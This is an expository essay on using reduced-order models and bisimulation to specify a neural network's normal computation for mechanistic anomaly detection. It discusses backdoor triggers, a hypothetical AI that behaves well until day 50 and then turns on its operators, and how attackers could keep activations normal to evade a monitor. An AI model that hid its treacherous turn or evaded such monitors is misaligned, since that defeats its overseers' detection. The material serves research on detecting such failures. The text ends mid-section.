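# Reduced-order models as specifications of a neural network's normal computation

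## What would it mean to specify a network's computation by a smaller model?

A reduced-order model is a small system used in place of a large one. Control engineers, whose equations can have thousands of variables, look for a version with a few dozen and can often prove a limit on how much the outputs of the two will differ. Computer scientists similarly check a program or a circuit by merging states that behave alike and verifying the smaller machine that results.

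A specification states what a system should do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. Nobody writes one for the inside of a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, and its developers usually cannot say what steps it takes from input to output. A reduced model might serve as the specification. Suppose a small system's steps match the network's on inputs where the network behaves well. We could then run both on a new input, and if their steps stopped matching, that would be a reason to think the network was no longer computing in its usual way. This requires definitions of "step" and "match", and an argument that the inside of the network is the right place to look.

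### States, steps and the abstraction map

All three appear, at least in outline, in Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023), a plan for a formal theory of "abstractions of computations". The agenda is at an early stage and has no theorems or experiments, but its definitions are clear.

Jenner defines a computation as a set of memory states and a rule that carries out a single step. Separately, one function encodes an input as a starting state, a test checks whether the computation has finished, and another function decodes the last state into an output. In a finite automaton, the memory state is the automaton's current state plus the input it has not yet read. In a Turing machine, it is the tape and the state register.

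A neural network's computation can be divided into steps in more than one way. In a feedforward network, each step naturally applies one layer. The memory state consists of the current layer's activations (the numbers its units output) and the layer's position, which is needed because each layer has its own weights. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward, so its steps are time steps. Jenner also considers a finer division, in which the nodes of a circuit receive their values one by one in a fixed order, and nodes without a value yet count as "undefined".

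The full system has a set of states M and a step rule F. An abstraction map α sends each state in M to a state of the reduced model, and R is the set of the reduced model's states. The map discards information. Some of this may concern behaviour, such as the later digits of an output when only the first five matter, and some may concern implementation, such as the choice of sorting algorithm when pseudocode contains only the line "sort this list".

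An arbitrary map of this kind need have nothing to do with how the system works. For that, the reduced model needs a step rule of its own, G, and the two rules have to agree:

α(F(m)) = G(α(m)) for every state m in M.

The left side advances the full system one step and then applies the abstraction map to the result. The right side applies the map first and then advances the reduced model one step. If the two sides are equal, the map commutes with the step.

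Many maps fail this test. In an earlier post, Jenner's *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, someone draws red, green and blue balls from an urn and tracks only the product of the blue and red counts so far. A product of four could mean four blue and one red, or two of each. If the next ball is blue, the product becomes five in the first case and six in the second. The current product isn't enough to predict the next one, so no rule G exists for it.

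When a rule G exists, it is unique, provided that every reduced state is the image of at least one full state. We can assume this without loss of generality, because we can delete reduced states that never arise. For any reduced state r and any full state m with α(m) = r, the commuting condition requires G(r) = α(F(m)). The right-hand side depends only on the map α and the full system's step F, so it determines G(r). No such G exists if two full states m and m′ both map to r but their successors map to different reduced states, because G(r) would need two values.

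Someone writing such a specification therefore chooses only the map, and the full system determines the rest. This choice can go badly wrong, because a map that keeps everything and a map that keeps nothing both commute perfectly. Jenner proposed excluding these maps by also requiring that the model be small and help predict some chosen aspect of the output.

None of this was new in 2023. In *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, Jenner calls the idea "very, very far from new" and connects it to bisimulation, a computer science notion of sameness between systems. The post also covers systems that take an action or read a symbol at every step, for which the condition becomes α(F(m, b)) = G(α(m), b) for every state m and symbol b.

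Causal abstraction, a closely related idea used in philosophy and interpretability research, requires interventions to commute, where an intervention sets some of the system's variables by hand to see the effect. On the account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a low-level system implements a high-level computation when there is a translation between the two under which interventions on one have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the other. In the simplest version, each high-level variable has its own set of low-level variables, and a map determines its value from theirs. Causal abstraction therefore constrains what would happen if someone intervened on the system, whereas Jenner's condition concerns the system's own step.

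### When the two routes disagree

Real networks will rarely satisfy the equation exactly. Jenner calls an abstraction that commutes only roughly "leaky". The earlier post notes that defining "roughly" would require a distance between reduced states and a probability distribution over full states.

If the full system is in state m at step t of a run, the mismatch at that step is the distance between α(F(m)) and G(α(m)). If the map commutes, the mismatch is zero at every step of every run. Otherwise it varies from run to run and from step to step. Both values are computed from the true current state, so an error at one step does not carry over into the mismatch at the next. Someone grading the reduced model as a whole would use the distribution of mismatches, for instance its average over many ordinary runs, while a monitor would look at the individual values.

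Leakiness also invalidates the argument for a unique G. Full states that share an image now have successors with slightly different images, so the reduced step has to be a compromise among them. Jenner expected it would have to output a probability distribution over next states.

People disagreed from the start about how much it matters that an abstraction doesn't commute exactly. In the comments on the agenda, one commenter argued that abstractions almost always leak, and that a safety result which needs exact commuting is probably missing 90% of the work. Jenner agreed that practically no abstraction of a neural network would commute perfectly, and that errors might build up in ways that are hard to handle, but thought the exact case was a sensible place to start as long as its lessons carry over. Both seem right, the commenter about leaks and Jenner about where to start. But studying the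 exact case only establishes what zero mismatch means, and we would still need to work out how large a mismatch has to be before it is meaningful.

A second limitation, which comes up sooner in practice, is that the condition pairs one step of the full system with one step of the reduced model. A network may well take several layers to do what the reduced model does in one step. Jenner suggested letting the abstraction also specify which moments count as high-level steps, so that the map applies only at those moments. For a deep network, this means choosing the moments as well as the map.

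### The usual reason for an output

Such a specification might help with a problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works largely on the theory of making AI systems safe. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu, begins with a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Usually the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it would predict the same picture for a different reason if a thief were about to swap in a good fake or tamper with the cameras.

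Christiano then simplifies the story. The function f is the model together with some numerical property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. D is a set of trusted data, meaning inputs on which we take the model's behaviour to be normal. On D, f varies around its average, E[f], for certain reasons. Given a new input x*, how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] do those same reasons explain, and how much comes from something new?

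Later work sets up the problem in the same way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) imagine a defender who receives a trained network without knowing how it was trained, and who has a small set of trusted samples on which it is known to behave normally. For each new input, the defender must judge whether the output comes from mechanisms the network also uses on the trusted samples or from a mechanism it doesn't use on them. In their example, an image classifier may answer "airplane" because it detected the features of an airplane, or because it detected a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker taught it to associate with that label. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and backdoors are the usual test case because the experimenter knows that a second mechanism exists.

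A mechanistic anomaly is an output that comes from an unusual internal process, whether or not the input or the output looks unusual. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but Christiano points out that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier.

Xu gave an example of each in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023). A system that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any it met in training, and adds them by the same algorithm as always. The input is new and the processing is not, so a good detector should stay quiet. The other example is a system that checks every day whether it is before day 50, behaves well if so, and turns on its operators if not. Training stops at day 40. Any account of why the system behaved well in training has to include the fact that the check always came out the same way, and on day 50 that stops being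 true. A detector could flag the change without knowing what the system is about to do. (Whether a change of this kind is always bad is a separate matter.)

There is no agreed definition of a "reason" or a "mechanism". ARC's attempt uses heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but can be overturned by further information. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, say that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They list abstractions, causal or otherwise, as one possible way to formalise "reasons". They ultimately judge abstractions less general than heuristic arguments, but think there are already tractable ways to use them on large networks. Jenner's own interests had by then shifted towards experiments, and a later post on *ejenner's shortform* concludes that doing purely conceptual work alone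 and early in a career had not been a good use of time in expectation.

The two lines of work together give a candidate definition. We first fit a reduced model to the network on trusted data. An output then counts as arising for the usual reason if the mismatch between the model and the network stays near zero throughout the run that produced it.

### Why compare the steps and not only the outputs

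It would be simpler for the smaller model to match only the network's outputs. Jenner's agenda makes the best case for this with a hypothetical short Python program that is guaranteed to produce outputs close to the network's but uses an entirely different algorithm. Such a program would be very useful even though it wouldn't mirror anything inside the network.

Jenner suggests in reply that such a guarantee could come from approximating the network's internal structure. The hypothesis is that, for complicated computations, this is the most tractable way to get an approximation of input-output behaviour that holds across many inputs. One can train a smaller model to copy the larger one on a narrow range of inputs, but nothing ensures that the copy will generalise as the original does. Jenner admits having little justification for the hypothesis except that it seems plausible and holds in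 some examples.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note on transcoders, provides some later support. A transcoder replaces one layer of a network. It predicts the layer's output from its input, using only a few active units at a time so that people can follow what it does. Olah warns that a replacement may match the outputs on the data through a different mechanism and then generalise differently. Requiring it to match at each step makes this less likely. For example, Olah suggests that two sorting algorithms are probably the same if they must agree on the contents of memory after every operation.

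A smaller model can closely match a single step of a network's computation and still produce that step differently. In the same note, Olah's toy layer computes absolute values, and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds essentially the right mechanism. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a unit that recognised that input and reproduced the answer from memory, which the layer itself does not have. A step that looks atomic from outside may therefore need to be split into smaller steps.

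A more direct argument than Jenner's applies to anomaly detection, and it does not depend on the hypothesis. In the vault, the output looks the same whether or not a theft has taken place, so a monitor that compares only outputs cannot detect the theft, however good its copy of the network is.

A serious objection to using a reduced model is that attackers can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while the network's internal activations resemble normal ones. Keenan and colleagues avoid activations for this reason. They instead measure how strongly the network's loss on a test input and its losses on trusted samples rise and fall together under small changes to the weights. A reduced model depends on activations through the abstraction map, so it is vulnerable to these attacks. An attacker who can keep the mapped states on their usual path can keep the mismatch at zero.

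### A ten-state parity machine

A machine small enough to check by hand can illustrate these definitions. It reads a string of bits and is supposed to output the string's parity (1 if the string so far contains an odd number of ones, 0 if even), but it has a flaw.

The state is a pair (p, q). The first entry, p, is the running parity. The second, q, runs from 0 to 4 and counts consecutive ones. Two values of p and five of q make ten states, and the machine starts in (0, 0). Its step rule F is:

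- On a 0, p stays as it is and q goes back to 0.
- On a 1 with q below 4, p flips and q goes up by one.
- On a 1 with q equal to 4, p stays as it is, which is the error, and q goes back to 0.

The output is p. The abstraction map keeps p and drops q. The reduced model has two states, 0 and 1. It keeps its state when the input is 0 and switches when the input is 1, which is all it needs to do to compute parity correctly. The distance between two reduced states is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not.

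On the string 1 0 1 1 the two routes agree at every step.

| Bit | State before | State after | Step, then abstract | Abstract, then step | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On 1 1 1 1 1 they agree four times and then part.

| Bit | State before | State after | Step, then abstract | Abstract, then step | Mismatch |
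|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mismatch appears only at the fifth consecutive 1. Ten states and two possible bits make twenty combinations, and the map commutes on eighteen of them. The exceptions are (0, 4) and (1, 4) when the next bit is a 1. No reduced step on p alone could commute on all twenty, because (0, 0) and (0, 4) both map to 0, but on a 1 the first goes to a state with p = 1 and the second to a state with p = 0.

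Suppose the trusted data are the strings that never contain five ones in a row. On those strings the machine can still reach all ten states, but it never receives a 1 when q = 4. The eighteen remaining combinations of state and input are consistent, and by the earlier argument they leave exactly one possible reduced step, the rule that flips on every 1. The trusted data therefore give correct parity as the machine's specification, even though the machine does not always compute it.

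The machine also distinguishes unusual inputs from unusual processing. A string of a million zeros would be very unusual, but the machine handles it without a mismatch. The string 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 is an ordinary result of seven coin flips, but it triggers the error.

If a 0 follows the five ones, the mismatch returns to zero although the output is still wrong, because the machine now holds p = 0 and updates it as the reduced model would. The mismatch marks the step at which the machine departs from its usual rule, so a monitor that checks only the last step of a run would miss this error. If five more ones follow instead of the 0, the machine makes the same error again at the tenth bit. The two missed flips cancel, and the machine outputs 0, the correct parity of ten ones. Comparing only the final output with the right answer would reveal neither error, while the mismatch was 1 at both the fifth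 and tenth bits.

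## What does balanced truncation guarantee, and does it carry over to neural networks?

We found the parity machine's abstraction map by inspection, which works for ten states but not for ten thousand. For linear systems, we can compute the map with balanced truncation, a method from control engineering. It ranks the directions in which a system's state can move, drops the weak ones, and gives an error bound that we can calculate in advance. To use the reduced models as specifications, we need to know what this bound covers.

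The system has the form

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

The state x is a list of n numbers, x′ is its rate of change, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A describes how the state variables influence one another, B how the input drives them, and C how they combine into the output. The matrices are fixed, and the system must be stable, meaning that every state decays to zero without input. We want a system of the same form that has only k state variables and whose output stays close to y.

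### Driving a state and seeing it

We can delete a direction from the state space without changing the response of a system that starts at rest if no input can move the state in that direction, or if movement in that direction never affects the output. Rudolf Kalman's earlier theory of minimal systems removes such directions. In *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, Moore (1981) pointed out that an arbitrarily small change to the model can alter the number of these directions, so he measured how strongly each direction responds to inputs and how strongly it affects outputs.

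*Model Reduction for Control System Design* (Enns, 1985) explains Moore's idea with two thought experiments that give these measurements a geometric meaning. In the first, the system starts at rest and receives an input with at most one unit of energy, where energy is the integral of the squared signal. The states it can reach fill an ellipsoid that is long in the directions in which inputs easily move the state. In the second, the system starts in some state and receives no input, and we measure the energy of the output as the state decays. The starting states that produce exactly one unit of output energy also form an ellipsoid. This ellipsoid is short in the directions that strongly affect the output, because a small displacement in those directions is enough to produce one unit of output energy.

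A matrix called a Gramian describes each ellipsoid. The controllability Gramian P gives the first, with semi-axes equal to the square roots of its eigenvalues. The observability Gramian Q gives the second, with semi-axes equal to one over the square roots of its eigenvalues. Both are defined by integrals over all future time, but in practice we get them by solving two Lyapunov equations, which are linear in the unknown entries:

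AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0

AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0.

### Balancing and truncating

Neither Gramian alone can rank the directions, because a direction may be easy to drive but barely affect the output, or the reverse. The entries of both Gramians also depend on the units of the state variables. If we halve the unit of one variable, its value doubles and it looks easier to drive, but each unit of it has half the effect on the output.

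The product PQ avoids this problem. A change of coordinates x = Tz turns P into T⁻¹PT⁻ᵀ and Q into TᵀQT, so PQ becomes T⁻¹(PQ)T, which has the same eigenvalues. The square roots of these eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. Each one measures how strongly a direction is both driven by inputs and visible in outputs.

Moore showed that some choice of T makes the two Gramians equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. In these balanced coordinates, the two ellipsoids have the same axes. The columns of T are suitably scaled eigenvectors of PQ.

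To truncate, we keep the first k balanced coordinates and split the matrices to match. A has four blocks: A₁₁ describes how the kept states affect one another, A₁₂ how the discarded states affect the kept ones, A₂₁ the reverse, and A₂₂ how the discarded states affect one another. The reduced model uses A₁₁ and the corresponding parts B₁ and C₁, and ignores everything else:

r′ = A₁₁r + B₁u, ŷ = C₁r.

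If σₖ is strictly larger than σₖ₊₁, this model is stable too. It is also balanced, with Hankel singular values σ₁ to σₖ.

### The error bound

If both systems start at rest, then for every input

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2(σₖ₊₁ + … + σₙ) ‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the square root of the input's energy over the whole run, and likewise for the output error. The bound also has a version for single frequencies. If the input is a steady sine wave of size 1, the output error eventually becomes a sine wave no larger than twice the sum of the discarded values. A constant input counts as a wave of frequency zero.

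Enns proved this by removing one state at a time. Removing only the last state gives an error of size σₙ|1 + a| at each frequency, where a is a complex number of magnitude one. This error is at most 2σₙ, and it equals 2σₙ at frequency zero, where a = 1. The reduced model is still balanced, so the same argument applies to the next state, and the total error is at most the sum of the separate errors.

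No stable model with k states can have a worst-case frequency error below σₖ₊₁. This follows from Glover's 1984 characterisation of all the models that minimise a different measure of error, the Hankel norm. *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations* (Glover, 1989) rederives these results more simply. When balanced truncation drops one state, its error is therefore at most twice the best possible. When it drops many, the sum in the bound can be far larger than σₖ₊₁, and the bound may be too loose to be useful. Enns worked out two limiting cases. The actual error equals the bound for a system made of simple decays at widely separated rates. For a system made of lightly damped vibrations at well-separated frequencies, the error is smaller than the bound by a factor of n − k, the number of discarded states.

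The bound covers every possible input, but a specification drawn from trusted data doesn't need that much, so one might prefer a reduced model that is most accurate on the kinds of signal those data contain. Enns developed a version of balanced truncation that weights errors by frequency, but its guarantees are weaker. Enns proved stability only for weights on the input alone or the output alone, and offered only a conjecture about the error, which other researchers later refuted. Sreeram, Anderson and Madievski's *New results on frequency weighted balanced reduction technique* gives an example in which weights on both sides turn a stable system into an unstable reduced model. It also proposes a variant with guaranteed stability and an error bound.

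### A system with two states

A small system shows how all this works:

x₁′ = −0.5x₁ − 0.909x₂ + u

x₂′ = −0.909x₁ − 5x₂ + u

y = x₁ + x₂.

A has rows (−0.5, −0.909) and (−0.909, −5), where 0.909 is 1/1.1 rounded, and B and C contain only ones. The diagonal matrix P with entries 1 and 0.1 solves the first Lyapunov equation. The top-left entry is 2 × (−0.5) × 1 + 1 = 0, and the bottom-right entry is 2 × (−5) × 0.1 + 1 = 0. The off-diagonal entries are −0.909 × 0.1 − 0.909 × 1 + 1, which is zero up to rounding. Since A is symmetric and C is the transpose of B, the equation for Q is the same and has the same solution. The system is therefore already balanced, with Hankel singular values 1 and 0.1.

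One unit of input energy can push x₁ as far as 1 but x₂ only as far as 0.32. If we start x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0, the output has one unit of energy. If we instead start x₁ at 0 and x₂ at 1, the output has a tenth of a unit.

Truncation drops x₂ and leaves r′ = −0.5r + u with output ŷ = r. The error bound is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If we hold the input at 1, both systems settle to steady states, which we can find by setting the rates of change to zero.

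| | Full system | Reduced model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept state | 2.44 | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| Discarded state | −0.24 | none | |
| Output | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

The output error at frequency zero equals the bound, as follows from Enns's proof. Glover's lower limit implies that no stable one-state model of this system could have a worst-case error below 0.1.

Even for outputs, the guarantee limits the error's energy over the whole run and its size for steady sine waves, but not its size at every moment. In this system, an input that switches between 1 and −1 at certain times can briefly push the output error to about 0.6, three times the bound.

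### The outputs agree but the states do not commute

The kept state x₁ differs from the reduced model's state r by 0.44, more than twice the output error. The full system's output y is still close to the reduced model's output ŷ because the discarded state contributes −0.24 to y, which cancels much of the difference. The theorem allows this because it bounds only the difference between y and ŷ.

To test whether the reduction commutes, we use the abstraction map that keeps x₁ and drops x₂. Because time is continuous, we compare rates of change instead of steps. If we advance the full system and then abstract, the kept state changes at the rate −0.5x₁ − 0.909x₂ + u. If we abstract first and then advance the reduced model, the rate is −0.5x₁ + u. The two rates differ by 0.909x₂. Under the constant input, this difference settles at 0.22 and stays there for as long as the input lasts, even though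 the input is ordinary and the system has no fault.

In the parity machine, the discarded counter q affected the parity only when q was 4 and the next bit was a 1. Here the discarded state affects the kept one whenever the discarded state is nonzero, through the entry −0.909. For a linear system, the map that keeps the first k coordinates commutes if and only if the block A₁₂ is zero, so that the discarded directions never affect the kept ones. Balanced truncation discards directions with little joint effect from input to output, but these can still be strongly coupled to the kept directions because the method doesn't minimize A₁₂.

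The same system does have a one-state model that commutes. Let z = x₁ − 0.194x₂. The coefficients form an eigenvector of A, and substituting the two equations gives z′ = −0.323z + 0.806u. No other variable appears, so the mismatch is zero on every run. But if we compute the output from z alone, setting the other eigenvector's contribution to zero, a constant input of 1 gives 1.93 instead of 2.2. This error of 0.27 is larger than balanced truncation's 0.2. The choice of one-state model therefore depends on whether the designer wants the best output or exact commuting.

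The two aims coincide when a direction's Hankel singular value is zero, but the details depend on why it is zero. If the direction never affects the output, it cannot affect a direction that does, because it would then affect the output indirectly. We can therefore drop it, and the reduction commutes. If inputs cannot reach the direction, it may well affect the kept ones, but when the system starts at rest it stays at zero and contributes nothing to them. The reduction then commutes only on the states that actually arise, much as the parity machine commutes only on strings without five ones in a row.

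We could extend the guarantee to internal variables by listing them as additional outputs. The bound would then limit the accumulated error in the reduced model's predictions of those variables over a run, but we still could not use it to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate at a single step. Adding outputs can only raise the Hankel singular values, so we would generally have to keep more states for the same accuracy.

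### State space model layers

One family of neural networks contains systems of exactly this kind. A state space model layer reads a sequence item by item and updates an internal state by

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, yₜ = Cxₜ + Duₜ.

The matrices are fixed after training, and the nonlinear operations come between the layers. Designers use these layers for long sequences because the amount of computation per update depends on the size of the state, not on how much of the sequence the layer has already processed.

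In discrete time, the Lyapunov equations become APAᵀ − P + BBᵀ = 0 and AᵀQA − Q + CᵀC = 0. The bound for balanced truncation is still twice the sum of the discarded values. *All optimal Hankel-norm approximations and their L∞ error bounds in discrete-time* (2005) shows that Glover's bounds for Hankel-norm approximation also hold.

Trained layers are still usually hard to truncate. Ordinary training does not constrain the Hankel singular values, which tend to decay slowly, so any much smaller system must have a large error. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, added the sum of all layers' Hankel singular values to the training loss. They proved that this sum is differentiable even where two values cross and the individual values may not be, so gradient descent can minimise it. They also built A from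 two-by-two rotation blocks, which reduces the computation needed for the Gramians from order n³ to order n².

After training, they truncated the layers, choosing each layer's size so that each layer kept the same share of its total. The table gives test accuracy in percent after they removed 60%, 80% or 90% of the states. Guessing would score about 10% on the two image classification tasks and 50% on the others.

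| Task | Regularised: 60% | 80% | 90% | Unregularised: 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, in grey | 81.84 | 81.37 | 51.08 | 71.28 | 21.14 | 9.84 |
| MNIST digits | 99.45 | 98.90 | 86.95 | 91.32 | 11.05 | 10.55 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87.26 | 86.97 | 86.40 | 71.45 | 51.32 | 50.00 |
| Connected paths | 65.94 | 50.50 | 49.27 | 60.21 | 50.35 | 50.20 |
| Connected paths, large images | 87.74 | 54.02 | 51.97 | 56.09 | 50.16 | 50.14 |

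On the grey images, the layers started with 384 states each, and removing four fifths of the states barely reduced performance. The method largely failed on the smaller paths task, which was also the only task where regularisation barely changed the Hankel singular values. This is some evidence that the decay of these values makes a layer compressible.

The main limitation for specifying an existing network is that the regulariser must be applied during training. Changing coordinates afterwards can't help, because the Hankel singular values don't depend on coordinates. A network therefore has a small, accurate model of this kind only if its training produced one, by chance or by design.

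Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, truncated models during training. Their method, CompreSSM, periodically computes each layer's Hankel singular values, finds the fewest states whose values add up to a chosen share of the total, and cuts the layer to that size if the reduction is large enough. On most tasks, they attempted four cuts in the first tenth of training.

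On CIFAR-10, a network whose layers were cut from 384 states to about 93 during training reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the uncut network and 81.8% for one trained at the smaller size from the start. It trained about 1.5 times as fast as the uncut network. When cut to about 57 states, the network reached 84.4%, compared with 78.2% for one that started at that size. On several other tasks, state size hardly affected accuracy, and the method gave no consistent advantage.

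Cutting directions early in training is safe only if the weak ones stay weak. Chahine and colleagues bound how much the values can change in a single training update, but they could not prove that the ranking lasts, and rely on observing that it mostly did. A separate experiment supports using the ranking to choose what to cut. They reduced a layer for MNIST digits from 256 states to 32 by dropping the directions with the smallest values, random directions, or those with the largest values. Accuracy barely changed when they dropped the smallest, but it collapsed when they dropped the largest and did not recover in the remaining 90% of training.

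They also compared CompreSSM with Hankel regularisation on the digits. Regularised training ran about seventeen times slower than ordinary training and reached 95.9% accuracy at full size, compared with 97.3% without regularisation. That doesn't fit well with Schwerdtner and colleagues' report of compression with almost no loss of accuracy, although the networks differed. CompreSSM's results are less useful for specification because training continues after each cut, so the final small network is not a reduced model of any finished large one. The error bound applies only to the difference between the layer just before a cut and the layer just after it.

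Schwerdtner and colleagues truncate the layers of a trained network to get reduced models. Each truncated layer has a proven error bound, but the network as a whole does not, so the accuracies in the table are measured rather than guaranteed. An error in the first layer's output passes through nonlinear functions and changes the second layer's input, so a bound for the whole network would need a limit on how much the later layers can amplify that error.

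The truncated layers also don't commute, although the original layers make exact commuting easy. In Schwerdtner and colleagues' design, A consists of separate blocks, and many other state space layers use a diagonal A. Each block or coordinate then evolves by itself, like z in the two-state example, so if we drop some of them, the rest evolve exactly as before. Balancing mixes the coordinates, so this property is lost.

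Giving up exact commuting may not always improve accuracy. Schwerdtner and colleagues compare their results with LAST, an earlier method that removes whole states from layers with a diagonal A. With 70% of the states removed, LAST scored 89.17% on the digits, while balanced truncation without regularisation scored 13.35%. On the grey images, balanced truncation scored slightly higher, at 41.98% against 36.66%. The networks were not identical, so the comparison is rough. With regularisation, balanced truncation did far better on both tasks, but nobody seems to have combined such training with a reduction that commutes.

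The theory also does not cover newer layers such as those in Mamba, whose matrices change with the input, so they have no single pair of Gramians. Chahine and colleagues note that one could look for Gramians that satisfy the corresponding inequalities for every input, but that these may not exist and would take a lot of computation to find. Instead, they average the matrices over inputs and truncate the averaged system. The averaged system may not be stable, and a bound for it is not guaranteed to hold for the real one.

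### Ordinary deep networks

Most networks have no linear recurrence to analyse. In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) treat each layer as one time step and its activations as the state. Jenner proposed the same division into steps for feedforward networks. Hamadouche and Hussain then estimate both Gramians from data.

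For controllability they use the covariance of a layer's activations over a sample of inputs, which shows the directions that the data excite. For observability they compute the derivatives of the network's output scores with respect to the activations, and average their squares over the sample. A third test combines the two matrices in the way that yields squared Hankel singular values in a linear system. It keeps enough directions to retain 99.99% of the total. (By this rule, the two-state example would keep both its states, since 0.01 is about 1% of 1.01.)

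Their first network classified MNIST digits and had four hidden layers of 256 units, 1,024 in all. The covariance test kept 998 directions and the derivative test 661, but the combined test kept only 277, with 114, 90, 63 and 10 in the four layers. The data vary along almost every direction, and many directions can affect the output, but relatively few meet both conditions to a meaningful degree. In a larger network for CIFAR-10, the combined test reduced 4,608 directions to 1,339.

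Hamadouche and Hussain use these numbers to build two kinds of reduced model. The projected model keeps the original weights but replaces each layer's activations with their coordinates along the chosen directions. Its accuracy was 96.00% on the digits, compared with 96.60% for the full network, and 53.71% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.45%. The realised model is a new network with the smaller widths, trained from scratch. It reached 95.45% on the digits with about a quarter of the parameters, and 54.44% on CIFAR-10 with about a sixth.

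These compression results are good but are weak evidence that the tests found the directions that matter. The comparison includes no new networks of similar size with widths chosen differently, so the small networks might have done as well with other widths. Removing neurons from the CIFAR-10 network to reach the same widths, then training it further, gave 55.22%, slightly better than the realised model.

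The realised model is also of no use as a specification, because it takes only its widths from the original network. Its activations are in its own coordinates, and there is no abstraction map from one network to the other. The projected model does have such a map. Each step rebuilds an approximate activation vector from the reduced coordinates, applies the original layer, and projects the result. This model needs more storage than the full network, which is a serious drawback for compression but a minor one for monitoring. Hamadouche and Hussain report its accuracy and speed, but not the distance between its states and the projected states of the full network, which a monitor would need.

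Several of balanced truncation's guarantees for linear systems don't carry over to deep networks, most obviously the error bound. Hamadouche and Hussain say that no worst-case guarantee replaces it and that finding a general nonlinear bound is an open problem. The estimates also depend on the sample. In a linear system, A and B determine P, so it covers every possible input, whereas the covariance covers only the inputs in the sample. The derivatives are similarly limited, because they measure the effect of small changes around the sampled activations, and a large change may have a different effect.

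Dependence on data partly suits our purpose, since we want to describe what the network does on trusted data. But a direction that trusted inputs barely activate will count as negligible even if the network can use it, and a backdoor could well depend on such a direction. Hamadouche and Hussain warn that their tests may underestimate directions that become important when the inputs change.

Lall, Marsden and Glavaški estimated Gramians from data in 2002, before the method was used on neural networks. They worked on nonlinear control systems and used sampled responses in place of the Lyapunov equations. Schwerdtner and colleagues describe rigorous nonlinear reduction as an active research area, and it may yet produce a usable bound. If that bound again limits only the difference between outputs, the states will still fail to commute, because a nonlinear layer can carry activity from discarded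 directions into kept ones, as the entry −0.909 does.

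## How do bisimulation and bisimulation metrics decide which states can be merged?

Balanced truncation ranks directions in a space of numbers, but the parity machine has ten separate states and no directions. To shrink it, we have to decide which states can be merged. Computer scientists decide this with bisimulation, a grouping of states in which members of a group give the same output and move to the same groups. This exact test is so strict that no states in the parity machine can be merged. Bisimulation metrics replace the test with a distance, so a designer can merge states that are close enough. But two states can be close and still lead to completely different outputs much later.

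### Exact merging

For a deterministic machine, a grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same group meet two conditions:

- s and s′ give the same output.
- For every input b, F(s, b) and F(s′, b) are again in the same group.

If α sends each state to its group, the second condition is the commuting condition. It does not imply the first. In the parity machine, the map that keeps the counter q and drops the parity p commutes, since the counter's next value never depends on p, but q alone does not determine the output.

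A machine usually has several bisimulations, and the one with the fewest groups gives the smallest model. Partition refinement finds it by first grouping states that have the same output. It then separates any two states in a group that move to different groups on the same input, and repeats this until no group splits.

The parity machine starts with two groups of five states. Reading a 0 sends any two states with the same p to (p, 0), so only their successors on a 1 can separate them.

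| Round | States that split off | What a 1 does to them | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 |
| 1 | (0, 4) and (1, 4) | Fails to flip the parity | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 3) and (1, 3) | Leads to a state with q = 4 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, 2) and (1, 2) | Leads to a state with q = 3 | 8 |
| 4 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Leads to a state with q = 2 | 10 |

After four rounds, each of the ten states is in its own class. Refinement separates two states only if no bisimulation can merge them, so no smaller model can preserve the output and be exact on every input. The error occurs at only one value of the counter, but an exact model must keep the whole counter to predict it.

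The result changes if we leave out the steps that never occur on trusted inputs, which here are strings without five ones in a row. The first round then finds nothing to split, and refinement stops with the two states of the correct parity counter. So exact merging can produce the specification we want if we first restrict the inputs. This is harder for a real network, because we only have a sample of trusted inputs and can't tell whether a step missing from the sample would occur on other trusted inputs.

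### Lumpability

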